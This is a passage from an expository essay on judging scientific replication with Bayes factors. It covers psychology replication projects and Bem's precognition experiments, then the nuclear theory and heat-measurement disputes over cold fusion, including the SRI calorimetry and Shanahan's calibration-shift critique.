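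Suppose the original effect was three standard errors from zero, and a repeat of the same size finds an effect 2.5 standard errors from zero. The repeat favours the advocate by only 3.5 to 1 at level 10, so it fails, but by 7.4 to 1 at level 3, so it succeeds. The odds equal the level at a little over 5, which is the sceptical Bayes factor. The replication Bayes factor for the same data is about 15. Pawel and Held's measure is stricter because a weak original result lowers it. It can never exceed the best Bayes factor that the original could have given alone, which is 18 at three standard errors and only about 2 at two.

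The two measures also handle shrinkage differently. If the true effect is a small fraction of the reported one, a large enough repeat will still push the replication Bayes factor as high as one likes, because the effect is not zero. The sceptical Bayes factor has a limit. In *Assessing replication success via skeptical mixture priors*, Consonni and Egidi (2024) prove that even an infinitely large repeat cannot overwhelmingly favour the advocate over the sceptic, since both allow for some effect and disagree only about its likely size. The replication Bayes factor is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to know whether an anomaly exists at all, and the sceptical Bayes factor to someone who suspects that the first report exaggerated its size.

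Neither measure can detect a systematic error, because both assume that the original and the repeat differ from the truth only by random scatter. By both measures, OPERA's second run would have been a successful replication, even though the same fibre was still loose.

### A second look at the psychology project

Etz and Vandekerckhove (2016), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Reproducibility Project*, calculated Bayes factors for 72 of the psychology studies and their repeats. They called a Bayes factor of 10 or more strong evidence. Before correction, 43% of the original studies had strong evidence for their effect. Journals prefer significant results, so Etz and Vandekerckhove modelled several ways this preference could have affected which results were published, and averaged over them. After this correction the figure was 26%, compared with 21% for the repeats.

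In 64% of the pairs of original and repeat studies, neither study had strong evidence, and in 11% both did. In the remaining 18 pairs, only the study with the larger sample did. Etz and Vandekerckhove conclude that many effects failed to replicate because the original evidence for them was poor, and that unknown differences in conditions are not needed to explain the failures. Not every failed repeat, then, contradicts the original finding.

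No repeat in their analysis strongly favoured the absence of an effect, but that does not show that the effects are real. The result is partly due to the hypothesis they chose, which allows an effect in either direction, possibly a very small one. With a modest sample, that is hard to distinguish from no effect. Etz had earlier used the replication Bayes factor, in which the alternative is an effect like the published one, and roughly 20% of the repeats strongly favoured no effect.

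### Parapsychology as a blank run

Ioannidis also imagined a "null field", in which there is nothing to discover. Its researchers would still publish positive findings, but the size of the effects they claimed would measure only the bias in their methods. For example, if 60 studies each linked a different nutrient to a tumour that diet does not cause, the reported risks would measure that bias.

Parapsychology, the study of telepathy, precognition and similar claimed abilities, may be the nearest thing to a field with no real effects to find. If these abilities don't exist, its literature shows what results research can produce when every hypothesis is false. In 2011 the Cornell psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in a leading psychology journal, and eight of them gave statistically significant results. In the first, people guessed which of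 two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and the computer picked the position only after they had guessed. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.1% of the time.

Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues soon reanalysed the experiments with Bayes factors. Of ten tests, one gave more than weak support for precognition, three gave more than weak support for chance, and six were inconclusive. Bem and the statisticians Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson replied that this analysis assumed effects far larger than anyone in the field expected. They found that the nine experiments together favoured precognition by more than 13,000 to 1 under a prior concentrated on small effects. Their objection to the original prior was reasonable, since a Bayes factor for a small effect depends heavily on the effect size one expects. In 2015 Bem and colleagues pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported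 a Bayes factor of about five billion.

Believers and sceptics then designed a repeat of Bem's first experiment together. In the Transparent Psi Project (2023), computers uploaded the data as participants produced them, and outside auditors watched the procedure. Some 2,100 people made nearly 38,000 guesses and got 49.89% right. The standard error is about a quarter of a percentage point, so the result is about twelve standard errors below Bem's figure.

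Parapsychologists answer that the effect is small and changeable. In their pooled analysis, tasks that called for quick, unreflective responses worked better than slow ones, and some of them think that the attitudes of participants and experimenters matter. They can also fairly object that calling their subject a null field assumes what the sceptic set out to prove. A sceptic who estimates bias by assuming that precognition is unreal should not then use the estimate as evidence against precognition, though it is still a legitimate guide to the false-report rate in other fields. If the effect is as changeable as parapsychologists suggest, experiments have a low chance of detecting it even if it is real, which makes their successes weaker evidence too.

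If precognition is not real, dozens of laboratories, most of them presumably honest, produced a literature with a calculated Bayes factor in the billions for an effect that doesn't exist. The calculation compared precognition only with chance, as the calculation for Mrs Stewart's card-guessing did. The average effect in Bem's pooled experiments was about 0.09 standard deviations, which a small bias in reporting or procedure could fully explain.

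### From psychology to palladium

The success rates of these projects, about half, describe claims that were fairly plausible to begin with, so a physicist cannot apply them to an unexplained result. Suppose that half of the published findings in social science are true, and that each had a Bayes factor of 5.7, the table's value for a bias of 10%. The typical hypothesis then had a prior probability of about 15%. A physics anomaly with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and the same Bayes factor would have a probability of 0.06%. Even if the physicist's laboratory were good enough to justify a Bayes factor of 80, the probability would be only 0.8%.

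Findings in psychology and physics also fail for different reasons. Much of the failure in psychology comes from results that barely met the one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance, in samples too small to support firm conclusions. Chance is not a similar concern when a calorimeter shows several watts of unexplained heat for days, so Bailey's record of disagreements between physical measurements is a better guide to how often such a reading might be wrong.

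Shrinking effects also mean different things in psychology and in cold fusion. Journals that accept mainly significant results will publish lucky overestimates, so even true effects in psychology tend to look smaller the second time. SCORE estimated that about 90% of the claims in a subsample of its papers were significant, so such overestimates could be common. Luck explains little of the size of a result many standard deviations from zero. If excess heat dwindles as the calorimetry improves, the most likely explanation is that the early figures contained an error.

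SCORE gave the data from each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. An anomaly that depends on how one laboratory converts temperatures into watts deserves the same test. In the same programme, groups predicted whether claims would replicate and were right 76% to 78% of the time. This suggests that informed outsiders can spot many weak claims by reading them, but the evidence comes from social science, where the judges had seen many similar claims succeed and fail.

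The parapsychology record is most relevant to disputed effects that have many positive papers. If precognition is not real, that record makes it much easier to believe that a shared flaw could explain so many positive papers.

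## How improbable cold fusion was on nuclear theory

A set of positive papers may reflect a real effect or a shared flaw, and which is more likely depends on how probable the effect was to begin with. For cold fusion, that prior probability comes mostly from nuclear theory. Physicists can calculate how fast deuterium should fuse in palladium, and the rate is practically zero. The prior is the probability that this calculation leaves out something big enough to matter, not the calculated rate itself. Two people who agree on every line of the calculation can still disagree about that probability.

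### The rate that theory allows

A deuterium nucleus, or deuteron, consists of a proton and a neutron. Deuterons carry a positive charge and repel one another, and they can fuse only within about 10⁻¹⁴ metres, where the attractive nuclear force takes over. In a molecule of deuterium gas they are about 7,000 times further apart. At ordinary temperatures they have nowhere near enough energy to overcome the repulsion, but quantum mechanics gives them a small chance of "tunnelling" through it. For two bare deuterons the chance is roughly

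*exp(−√(986 ÷ E))*

where E is the energy of the collision in thousands of electronvolts (keV). Physicists call this the Gamow factor. At 10 keV, a typical energy in a fusion reactor, it is about 1 in 20,000. At 1 keV it is about 1 in 40 trillion. At room temperature, where E is about 0.000025 keV, it is about 1 in 10²⁷⁰⁰.

Electrons improve these odds enormously, because their negative charge cancels part of the repulsion. Two weeks after the Utah announcement, Koonin and Nauenberg (1989) calculated the effect for deuterium gas in *Cold Fusion in Isotopic Hydrogen Molecules*. The chance of tunnelling rises to about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and each molecule fuses at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶⁴ per second. Palladium with one deuterium atom per metal atom contains about 3 × 10²² pairs of deuterons per cubic centimetre. If these pairs fused as fast as those in the gas, a cubic centimetre would average less than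 one fusion every 10³³ years.

An ordinary fusion of two deuterons releases 3.65 million electronvolts (MeV) on average, so one watt takes about 1.7 trillion fusions a second. To produce one watt in a cubic centimetre of palladium, each pair of deuterons would have to fuse about 10⁵³ times faster than in deuterium gas. For the 10 watts that Fleischmann and Pons reported, the factor is 10⁵⁴. Even in fully loaded palladium, neighbouring deuterons sit about four times further apart than in a gas molecule, so the metal does not squeeze them together, as people sometimes imagine.

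The fusion rate is also extremely sensitive to the mass of the electrons. Koonin and Nauenberg considered heavier electrons, which would pull the nuclei closer together. Doubling the electron's mass would speed up fusion by a factor of 10²³, and making it ten times heavier would give about the rate that the Utah claim needed. They knew of no plausible way for a metal to have such an effect. But the muon behaves like an electron with 207 times the mass, and when muons replace electrons in hydrogen molecules, the nuclei fuse at a rate of about a trillion per second. This kind of cold fusion exists, and physicists still study it, although Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) notes that such work on exotic atoms won't solve the energy crisis.

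Experts have made large mistakes in this calculation. Koonin and Nauenberg's rate was ten billion times the previous estimate, which had neglected some of the energy that the electrons contribute. Reaching the rate needed for one watt would take about five more upward corrections by the same factor.

### Huizenga's three miracles

John Huizenga, a nuclear chemist at the University of Rochester, co-chaired the Energy Research Advisory Board's panel on cold fusion with Norman Ramsey. In his 1992 book *Cold Fusion: The Scientific Fiasco of the Century*, he argued that the claim needed three miracles, only one of which was the fusion rate.

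Another difficulty was the missing neutrons. Two deuterons that fuse form a helium-4 nucleus with about 24 MeV of surplus energy, and this nucleus almost always breaks up at once. About half the time it emits a proton and leaves tritium, and about half the time it emits a neutron and leaves helium-3. One watt of fusion power would therefore produce more than 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone nearby. The Utah cells gave off far too few neutrons for this, so if fusion was producing their heat, the nucleus could not have been breaking up in the usual way.

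The remaining miracle was the absence of energetic radiation. About once in ten million fusions, the helium-4 nucleus stays whole and releases its surplus energy as a gamma ray. If this became the normal outcome, the neutrons would disappear, but one watt of fusion power would produce about 260 billion gamma rays a second. To produce only heat, the nucleus would have to pass its energy to the metal. A single vibration of the metal's atoms carries a few hundredths of an electronvolt, so the energy would have to be split among hundreds of millions of vibrations. The nucleus normally breaks up within about 10⁻²¹ seconds, roughly a thousandth of the time light takes to reach the next atom.

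If these three departures from known physics are independent, their probabilities multiply. For illustration, if each has a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of all three is 1 in a million. Defenders reply that the departures are not independent. Some theorists in the field propose, for example, that a pair of deuterons could pass its energy directly to nearby palladium nuclei, with many nuclei acting together. This single process might speed up the reaction, prevent the usual break-up and spread the energy through the metal.

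The reply is logically sound. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of the fast rate by the probability that the neutrons are missing given the fast rate, and then by the probability that the radiation is missing given both. Suppose the fast rate had a probability of 1 in 100, and a process that explained it had a 1 in 5 chance of also removing the neutrons and then a 1 in 5 chance of removing the radiation. The combined probability would be 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in a million. The dispute is therefore about whether a process that speeds up fusion is also likely to change its products.

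Experiments with muons suggest that speeding up fusion need not change its products. Muons speed up fusion enormously, yet the reaction still makes neutrons and protons in the usual way. This is expected, because a muon or an electron affects how often two deuterons meet but has little influence on them once they are 10⁻¹⁴ metres apart. A theorist could propose a single mechanism that explains all the claimed effects, but that mechanism must also exist, and the more it has to explain, the fewer of the imaginable mechanisms will qualify. The proposal about palladium nuclei, for instance, requires many nuclei to act in a delicately coordinated way, which disturbances in the metal could easily disrupt.

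### Could theory have missed something?

The panel concluded that the claim would require the invention of "an entirely new nuclear process". That is a fair summary of the theory, but it leaves open how improbable such a process is. Julian Schwinger, who shared the 1965 Nobel Prize in physics for work on quantum electrodynamics, thought a new process was worth looking for. He argued that experience with nuclei colliding in a near vacuum might not apply to nuclei held in a crystal. When *Physical Review Letters* rejected his paper on the subject, he resigned from the American Physical Society, the journal's publisher.

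Schwinger suggested that a deuteron was fusing with an ordinary hydrogen nucleus rather than with another deuteron, since heavy water always contains a little ordinary hydrogen. This reaction makes helium-3 and no neutrons, so it removes the need for one of the miracles. Koonin and Nauenberg had already noticed that it should be the faster of the two, at about 10⁻⁵⁵ per second in a molecule, because the lighter nucleus tunnels more easily. They wrote that if the experimenters were seeing any nuclear process, this was the more likely one. But even if every deuteron had a hydrogen partner, the reaction would be about 10⁴⁴ times too slow to produce one watt. It also normally gives off a 5.5 MeV gamma ray, so Schwinger still had to suppose that the crystal absorbed the energy.

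The interest of a physicist as eminent as Schwinger is some evidence that theory did not rule out cold fusion completely, and a prior of zero would be unreasonable. But his interest is only weak evidence for the claim itself, because he proposed that a mechanism might exist, and physicists have not since observed two fusing nuclei transferring millions of electronvolts to a crystal as heat.

Price argues more generally that faster-than-light neutrinos would overturn a basic principle of relativity, while cold fusion needs only an unnoticed way to release energy that everyone agrees is in nuclei. He compares that energy to water behind a dam, and knew of no "watertight" argument that nobody could release it at low temperatures. The physicist friend with whom he bet a dinner agreed about the physics but gave more weight to the OPERA team's reputation. Price adds that if theory alone had shown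 cold fusion to be impossible, there would have been no reason to make so much fuss about the failed replications.

Price is right that cold fusion does not conflict with the conservation of energy, and that this makes it less improbable than a perpetual motion machine. The difficulty is releasing the energy. A bottle of heavy water also contains this energy but does not explode, because its deuterium nuclei repel each other and, as the Gamow factor shows, almost never get close enough to fuse. Price also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard's idea worked because neutrons have no charge, so nuclei do not repel them. Deuterium nuclei are charged, so cold fusion would need some other way around the repulsion.

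### What beams and foils have shown

Messinger and colleagues quote Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, who told a workshop in October 1989 that a reaction probability "small, but much bigger than the Gamow factor would allow" would be a great discovery. Teller thought the work was worth continuing as pure science, but that it was too early to talk about applications. His remark points to two separate claims. The strong claim, made in 1989, is that deuterium in palladium produces watts of nuclear heat without an outside source of fast particles. The weak claim is that a surrounding metal changes how fast deuterium fuses, by whatever amount. Recent experiments have mostly tested the weak claim, by firing deuterons into metals at energies where fusion is rare but still measurable.

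In *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* (2025), Chen, Maiwald and colleagues at the University of British Columbia fired deuterons into one side of a palladium target with 30,000 volts. An electrochemical cell on the other side pushed in more deuterium, much as Fleischmann and Pons had done. Turning on the cell raised the number of neutrons by 11%, 15% and 18% in three targets. Filling the cell with ordinary water instead reduced the number by 88%, presumably because hydrogen displaced the deuterium. The experiment is convincing, but the increase needs no new physics, since more deuterium in the target leads to more collisions.

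The reactor produced about 10,500 fusions a second, or six billionths of a watt, from a beam that used 15 watts. Producing one watt would take about 160 million times as many fusions. The cell used an extra 0.76 watts and added about one billionth of a watt of fusion power. The paper's supplement calls this a "net energy gain" because the ratio of output to input rose slightly. With the high voltage off, the neutrons dropped to the background level.

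Experiments at lower energies have been more surprising. Physicists account for a metal's electrons by adding a screening energy, typically tens to hundreds of electronvolts, to the collision energy, E, in the Gamow factor. At high energies it hardly matters. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026) describes bombarding palladium and titanium foils at collision energies from 6.5 keV down to 0.25 keV. The yield fell steeply, as expected, until about 2 keV, and then stopped falling. At the lowest energy it was more than 10¹⁸ times the prediction for bare nuclei. The 2025 preprint (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2025) also puts it at nearly a billion times the prediction that allows for screening.

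The factor of 10¹⁸ does little to support the 10⁵³ that the strong claim needs, because the rate predicted for bare nuclei at 0.25 keV is so low that even 10¹⁸ times that rate is tiny. The background was about 0.007 protons an hour, and the weakest signals were 15 times that, or about one proton every ten hours. Even if the detector caught only one proton in a thousand, the foil would have been producing less than a tenth of a trillionth of a watt. The lowest energy, 0.25 keV, is also 10,000 times the energy of atoms at room temperature.

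By those figures, some of the points rest on only one or two protons, the yield of a 12- to 24-hour run at one proton every ten hours. The plateau is more secure than any single point because it covers several energies and both metals. But the background runs had the beam switched off, so they would not reveal false signals caused by the beam, and the team lists tests with other kinds of ion as future work.

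Czerski, Dubey and colleagues (2026) provide independent support in *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets*. At the University of Szczecin in Poland, they found similar plateaus in zirconium, titanium and palladium. A proton from a moving pair of deuterons should reach their detector with less energy than one from a pair at rest, and the protons in the plateau had the energy expected from pairs at rest. They conclude that the beam heats tiny tracks in the metal to about 1,080 kelvin and that deuterons already there fuse with one another. They attribute a roughly ten-million-fold increase in the fusion rate to a resonance, a state of helium-4 whose energy almost exactly matches that of two deuterons at rest.

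If so, fusion at ordinary thermal energies would be much easier than Koonin and Nauenberg calculated, and the fusion rate would be much less of a problem for the strong claim. The model correctly gives a plateau about 1,000 times higher in palladium than in zirconium, relative to the deuterium present, but there are reasons for caution. Titanium's measured screening energy was only 25 electronvolts, and the team had to assume about 370 inside the hot tracks to fit titanium's plateau. That change alone raises the fusion probability by more than twenty powers of ten. The explanation also seems easy to test. By the paper's own formula, a cubic centimetre of deuterated zirconium held at 1,080 kelvin in a furnace should emit at least millions of protons a second, unless something about the tracks besides their temperature matters.

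The two groups disagree about the cause. Karahadian and colleagues suggest unusually strong screening in the damaged surface of the foil. Czerski told Physics World (*Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils*) that the screening does not change and that the fusion is thermal. He welcomed the American result as confirmation, but noted that the data agree well for palladium and not for titanium.

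Neither group's numbers can be applied directly to an electrolytic cell. Karahadian and colleagues fitted a screening energy of 0.8 keV to palladium under the beam alone. If that value applied to deuterons moving freely through the metal at room temperature, each cubic centimetre would produce watts of ordinary fusion power and trillions of neutrons a second. Yet when the team loaded the foils with deuterium from heavy water and left the beam off, the closest they came to the Utah experiment, they detected nothing above background. If a defender answers that the Utah process emits no protons or neutrons, then the enhanced yields, which consist of ordinary protons and neutrons, are not evidence for that process either.

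### A new way for fused deuterons to decay

One finding does concern the products. In *Experimental signatures of a new channel of the DD reaction*, Dubey, Czerski and colleagues (2024) report that at low energies the fused nucleus often stays whole and releases its energy as an electron and a positron, the electron's antiparticle. They bombarded deuterated zirconium and covered a detector with aluminium thick enough to stop protons. The detector still showed a clear peak at the energy that fast electrons would deposit. They also detected extra gamma rays of 511 keV, which positrons give off when they meet electrons. They argue that earlier experimenters would have missed the electrons because they used thin detectors, in which the signal is lost in noise.

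With a 10-keV beam, the team counted 0.42 pairs for every proton, against 0.06 at 20 keV. They expect pairs to be the most common outcome below 5 keV. Three other ways of counting gave 0.83, 1.10 and 1.70 at 10 keV. These should all agree if protons and neutrons are equally common, as the team assumes, but the lowest and highest are about 14 combined error bars apart, so at least one must have a sizeable systematic error. The trend is better established than the absolute numbers, since all four methods gave a seven- to tenfold rise from 20 keV to 10 keV.

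This result supports the strong claim more than any other in these experiments, because it suggests that the usual products are not fixed at low energy, but it still falls far short. Dubey and colleagues estimate that the resonance decays into electron-positron pairs 14 times as often as into protons. If neutrons are as common as protons, one watt would still produce nearly 20 billion neutrons a second. That is about 50 times fewer than usual, but the Utah cells needed about a billion times fewer. The electrons and positrons would also carry up to about 23 MeV, and the gamma rays they produced would be impossible to miss. A pair channel would therefore reduce the neutrons but would not answer Huizenga's objection about energetic radiation.

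### How far the prior should move

A finding can raise the probability of a claim by at most a factor of one divided by the finding's own prior probability, for the same reason that a single report's Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 ÷ e. Physicists had measured electron screening in metals for more than twenty years before these experiments, so the weak claim in its basic form was already highly probable, and confirming it hardly raises the probability of the strong claim.

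The plateau was a surprise. Suppose someone gave it a 5% chance beforehand and now accepts it completely. That person could raise the probability of the strong claim by a factor of at most 20, from 1 in a million to 1 in 50,000, or from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 125 if the miracles share a cause. All these figures are illustrative. The full factor would be justified only if the strong claim made the plateau certain. But a process that makes heat without a beam or fast particles gives little reason to expect extra protons from a bombarded foil, so a factor of two or three is more reasonable.

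The weak claim now seems nearly certain, and the plateau more likely than not, though its cause is unresolved. The strong claim would get much more support from an experiment in which loading a metal made the usual protons and neutrons disappear while the energy came out as heat.

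## Cold fusion: the heat measurements and the search for nuclear products

Supporters of the strong claim think that electrolytic cells have already produced nuclear energy as heat without the usual radiation. Edmund Storms, formerly of Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Thomas Grimshaw reviewed the evidence for this in the Journal of Condensed Matter Nuclear Science's *Experiments and Methods in Cold Fusion* (2010). By 2007 Storms had counted 184 reports of excess heat, 61 of tritium, 55 of radiation and six of helium. Storms and Grimshaw wrote that the "number of failures is not important". That is true only if false reports are very rare, which depends on how experimenters measure the heat and what can go wrong.

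### The heat balance of a cell

No instrument reads excess heat directly. Experimenters estimate the heat leaving the cell, subtract what ordinary processes should supply, and call the remainder excess. For a cell at a steady temperature whose gases escape into the room, the balance is

*electrical power + excess heat = heat lost through the walls + energy carried off by the gases*

The electrical power going into the cell is the current multiplied by the voltage. Some of it splits the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, which carry that energy away as they bubble out. Fleischmann and Pons calculated this loss as 1.54 volts multiplied by the current. The remaining power warms the liquid until the cell loses heat to the surrounding water bath as fast as it gains it. To convert the temperature into watts, experimenters switch on a heater of known power and record how much warmer the cell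 gets.

Suppose a cell carries 1 amp at 5 volts. It takes in 5 watts, the gases carry off 1.54, and 3.46 remain as heat. If the calibration showed that the cell loses 0.346 watts for each degree above the bath, the cell should settle 10 °C above the bath. Now suppose its insulation has improved slightly since the calibration, so that it loses 3% less heat per degree. The same 3.46 watts will warm it by 10.31 °C. The experimenters multiply this by the old constant, get 3.57 watts, and report 0.11 watts of excess heat that does not exist. If the cathode is a palladium wire 1 millimetre thick and 10 centimetres long, they could report the excess as 1.4 watts per cubic centimetre, which sounds more impressive. A thermometer in a patch of liquid 0.3 °C warmer than the rest would cause an error of the same size.

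Measurements on an electrochemical cell can drift for many reasons. Albagli, Ballinger and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement and Analysis of Neutron and Gamma Ray Emission Rates*, reported several at MIT in cells modelled on the Utah ones. The heat loss changed as the liquid level fell, and large bubbles got stuck under the plastic supports. Material from the glass, the Teflon and the platinum anode seemed to have collected on the palladium, which can change the voltage. They used a heater to keep the cell at a constant temperature and looked for excess heat as a drop in the heater's power. Over 100 hours, loss of liquid alone caused a drift that they had to subtract.

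### The 1989 heat claim

Fleischmann and Pons reported that excess heat rose steeply with the current and was proportional to the volume of palladium. They also described a palladium cube that partly melted and vaporised, destroying the cell and part of the fume cupboard. They took no heat measurements during that event, so it is weak evidence about the source of the energy.

The MIT group's main objection was that some of the gas might not have escaped. If deuterium and oxygen recombine inside the cell, they release the energy that the calculation assumes they carried off. The table compares the excess heat that Fleischmann and Pons reported for their palladium rods with the heat from complete recombination, which is the current multiplied by 1.53 volts, the MIT group's figure.

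| Rod diameter | Current (mA per cm²) | Reported excess (watts) | Heat if all the gas recombined (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 8 | 0.0075 | 0.038 |
| 1 mm | 64 | 0.079 | 0.31 |
| 1 mm | 512 | 0.65 | 2.5 |
| 2 mm | 8 | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| 2 mm | 64 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 2 mm | 512 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| 4 mm | 8 | 0.153 | 0.154 |
| 4 mm | 64 | 1.75 | 1.23 |
| 4 mm | 512 | 26.8 | 9.8 |

In seven of the nine cases, recombination could supply all the excess. This undermines the claim that only a nuclear process could have produced the heat, but it does not show that recombination happened. Between a fifth and all of the gas would have to recombine, depending on the case. Fleischmann and Pons said that the heavy water they added to keep the cells full matched the amount expected if all the gas escaped. A cell running at 1 amp uses about 9 grams of heavy water a day, and recombination of a quarter of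 the gas would reduce that by more than 2 grams. Evaporation and droplets carried out by the bubbles could offset some of the reduction, but to produce the reported match they would have to offset almost exactly all of it.

The largest figure in the table, 26.8 watts, has a further weakness. Fleischmann and Pons ran the highest current through rods only 1.25 centimetres long and scaled the results up to 10 centimetres. If they simply multiplied by eight, the cell gave 3.35 watts, against at most 1.2 watts from recombination. The MIT group complained that they had not specified the scaling method, but scaling alone cannot explain why the heat exceeded what recombination could supply, since it multiplies both numbers.

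Poor stirring is a more plausible problem at low currents. At MIT, bubbles mixed the liquid well enough above about 18 milliamps per square centimetre, but errors appeared below that. Fleischmann and Pons reported heat at 8, where they bubbled extra deuterium through the cell to stir it when necessary. They listed no heat measurements on cells with ordinary water, a control that would have exposed many faults in the method. They described a platinum blank only for the tritium measurements.

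Later experimenters dealt with several of these objections. Some put a catalyst inside a sealed cell to recombine all the gas, so that no energy left with it. Others used flow calorimeters, which measure how much a moving liquid warms as it passes the cell, and so avoided relying on a single thermometer in a badly stirred cell.

### The SRI experiments

With support from the Electric Power Research Institute, Michael McKubre's group at SRI International, a research institute in California, pumped silicone oil past a sealed cell at about a gram a second and measured the oil's temperature on the way in and out (McKubre, Crouch-Baker and colleagues, 1994, *Isothermal flow calorimetric investigations of the D/Pd and H/Pd systems*). The group kept the total power constant by turning down a heater whenever the cell drew more. If there was no excess heat, the outlet temperature should have stayed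 the same.

In one heavy-water cell, the coolant's temperature rise varied by as much as 0.6 °C, equivalent to about 1 watt at the flow rate used. The sensors were accurate to about a thousandth of a degree. Across the experiments, the excess power was typically 5% to 10% and reached 28% of the electrical power going into the cell, or 24% of the total including the heater. All four heavy-water cells produced excess heat at some time. The one ordinary-water cell ran for 815 hours, and its excess power stayed within about 50 milliwatts of zero.

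In its best comparison, the group ran the ordinary-water cell and a heavy-water cell on the same current and measured both with the same meters. Neither cell showed excess heat during the first two increases in current. During the third, only the heavy-water cell did. A faulty power supply or voltmeter should have affected both.

This is much better evidence than the 1989 table. A fault that struck cells at random, whatever its frequency, would hit all four heavy-water cells and miss the ordinary-water one at most about 8% of the time. But one ordinary-water cell without excess heat cannot rule out a fault that depends on some ordinary difference between the two kinds of water. McKubre and colleagues did not consider that cell a strict control, because nobody knew in advance what it should do. They relied instead on the long periods when each cell showed no excess. Those periods show that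 the calorimeter could read zero excess, but not that it stayed accurate under the conditions in which the heat appeared.

### The 0.85 threshold

McKubre and colleagues thought that excess heat needed three conditions: a current above some critical value, a loading close to one deuterium atom per palladium atom, and several hundred hours at that loading. They tracked the loading through the metal's electrical resistance, which falls as the last sites fill. In their cells, a resistance 1.77 times that of pure palladium meant about 0.91 deuterium atoms per palladium atom, and 1.56 times meant about 0.99.

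By 1993, people in the field had simplified this into the rule Scaramuzzi described in Rome, which set a loading threshold of 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. The rule would explain why the MIT cells gave no heat, since their loading was only about 0.75. But cells that were loaded above the threshold and still gave no heat would count heavily against it.

In *Calorimetric studies of highly loaded deuterides and hydrides of palladium*, Green and Quickenden used a closed calorimeter to test the threshold, reached loading ratios above 0.90, and found no excess heat. The SRI results also count against the simple version of the threshold claim. The heavy-water cell in the paired experiment had already passed 0.95 before the two increases in current that produced no excess heat. In another cell, the loading peaked at a moderate current and then fell slightly while the excess heat kept rising.

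A high ratio of deuterium to palladium may still be one of several necessary conditions, as McKubre and colleagues proposed. But a claim with several conditions, some unknown, predicts much less. Current affects loading, bubbling, cell voltage and contamination of the metal's surface, so an error that grows with current could look like an effect of loading.

### Shanahan's shifting calibration

Kirk Shanahan, a chemist at the Savannah River National Laboratory who works with metals that absorb hydrogen, proposed a source of error that could remain even in closed cells. A calibration constant is valid only while heat escapes from the apparatus as it did during calibration, so the constant changes if the heat is released in a different place. Shanahan (2010), in *Comments on "A new look at low-energy nuclear reaction research"*, calls this a calibration constant shift.

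For example, suppose a sealed cell takes in 10 watts at 2 amps. The gases recombine on a catalyst above the liquid and release 3.08 watts there, while the other 6.92 watts appear in the liquid. The calorimeter detects 99% of the heat released in the liquid but only 94% of the heat released near the lid, where wires and pipes conduct some away. It detects 9.75 watts in total, so the experimenters multiply its readings by 1.026 to get 10. Later, half of the gas starts to recombine on the submerged electrode instead. The calorimeter now detects 9.82 watts, which the experimenters multiply by the same 1.026 to get 10.08. The cell appears to make 80 milliwatts of excess heat, although only the location of the heat has changed.

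Shanahan's original case used data from Storms that showed 780 milliwatts of excess heat from a platinum cathode. Platinum does not absorb hydrogen, so this was either a surprising new form of cold fusion or a false reading. Shanahan assumed there was no excess heat and calculated the calibration constant each run would then require. The constants varied by only about 1%, which is ordinary for a good instrument but enough to account for a signal ten times the assumed error.

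In *A New Look at Low-Energy Nuclear Reaction (LENR) Research* (2010), Marwan, McKubre and eight colleagues replied that nobody had observed such a shift, and that Shanahan had not explained why the calibration constant should change only when heat appeared. Melvin Miles had used a different type of calorimeter at the US Navy's laboratory at China Lake, California, and his calibrations had stayed steady for five years. In later work in Japan, he had also calibrated before, during and after periods of excess heat. The researchers argued that random shifts should produce apparent heat deficits as often as excesses, and they knew of no significant deficits. They added that with a flow calorimeter capturing 99% of the heat, a shift could affect only the remaining 1%.

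In *A Realistic Examination of Cold Fusion Claims 24 Years Later*, Shanahan (2012) replied that the shift was systematic, and that his ten critics had rebutted a random shift he had never proposed. He argued that recombination at the electrode always moves heat to where the calorimeter captures more of it, so the error is always positive. He thought a fragile surface layer, formed slowly from contaminants, caused the recombination. Such a layer would also explain the long delays before heat appears and why the effect varies with the palladium.

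Shanahan is right about the sign. The calibrations during excess heat are also weaker evidence against him than they seem, because a heater pulse tests only how well the calorimeter catches heat from that heater. But the argument about flow calorimeters is strong, because moving the heat can recover at most what the calorimeter was missing. The SRI group put the missing heat at 3% to 5% of the input, not 1%, so a shift might conceivably explain some of the smaller SRI signals, but not an excess of 24%. The same limit applies to the platinum data. Shanahan said that calorimeter caught over 98% of the heat, so moving the heat could account for 780 milliwatts only if the cell was handling at least 39 watts.

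That leaves the larger SRI signals without a specific ordinary explanation. One may still exist, since OPERA's loose fibre also went unidentified for months. The platinum result remains awkward for supporters, because most of them would have chosen that cell as a blank.

Fleischmann and Pons (1993) claimed a much larger output, more than 1 kilowatt per cubic centimetre, in cells that boiled dry. They judged from video that the last half of the liquid, about 2.5 moles of heavy water, had gone in ten minutes. Vaporising that much in that time would take about 170 watts, which Marwan and colleagues say was far more than the cell was receiving. Shanahan noticed that a second cell, for which nobody claimed anything unusual, had almost the same record of temperature and voltage. He also noted that the equation used to calculate the heat breaks down near the boiling point and ignores liquid lost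 as droplets. Droplets leave without absorbing the energy needed to vaporise them, so the time a cell takes to empty is a poor measure of heat unless someone checks how much liquid left as vapour.

### The gamma-ray error

Kowalski (2003), in *A negative evaluation of cold fusion claims*, argues that nuclear products are more convincing evidence than heat, for or against cold fusion. Tests for nuclear products are also far more sensitive. The MIT group's gamma-ray detectors would have revealed fusion by the known reactions at about a billionth of a watt per cubic centimetre, while its calorimeter needed at least 40 thousandths of a watt to detect heat.

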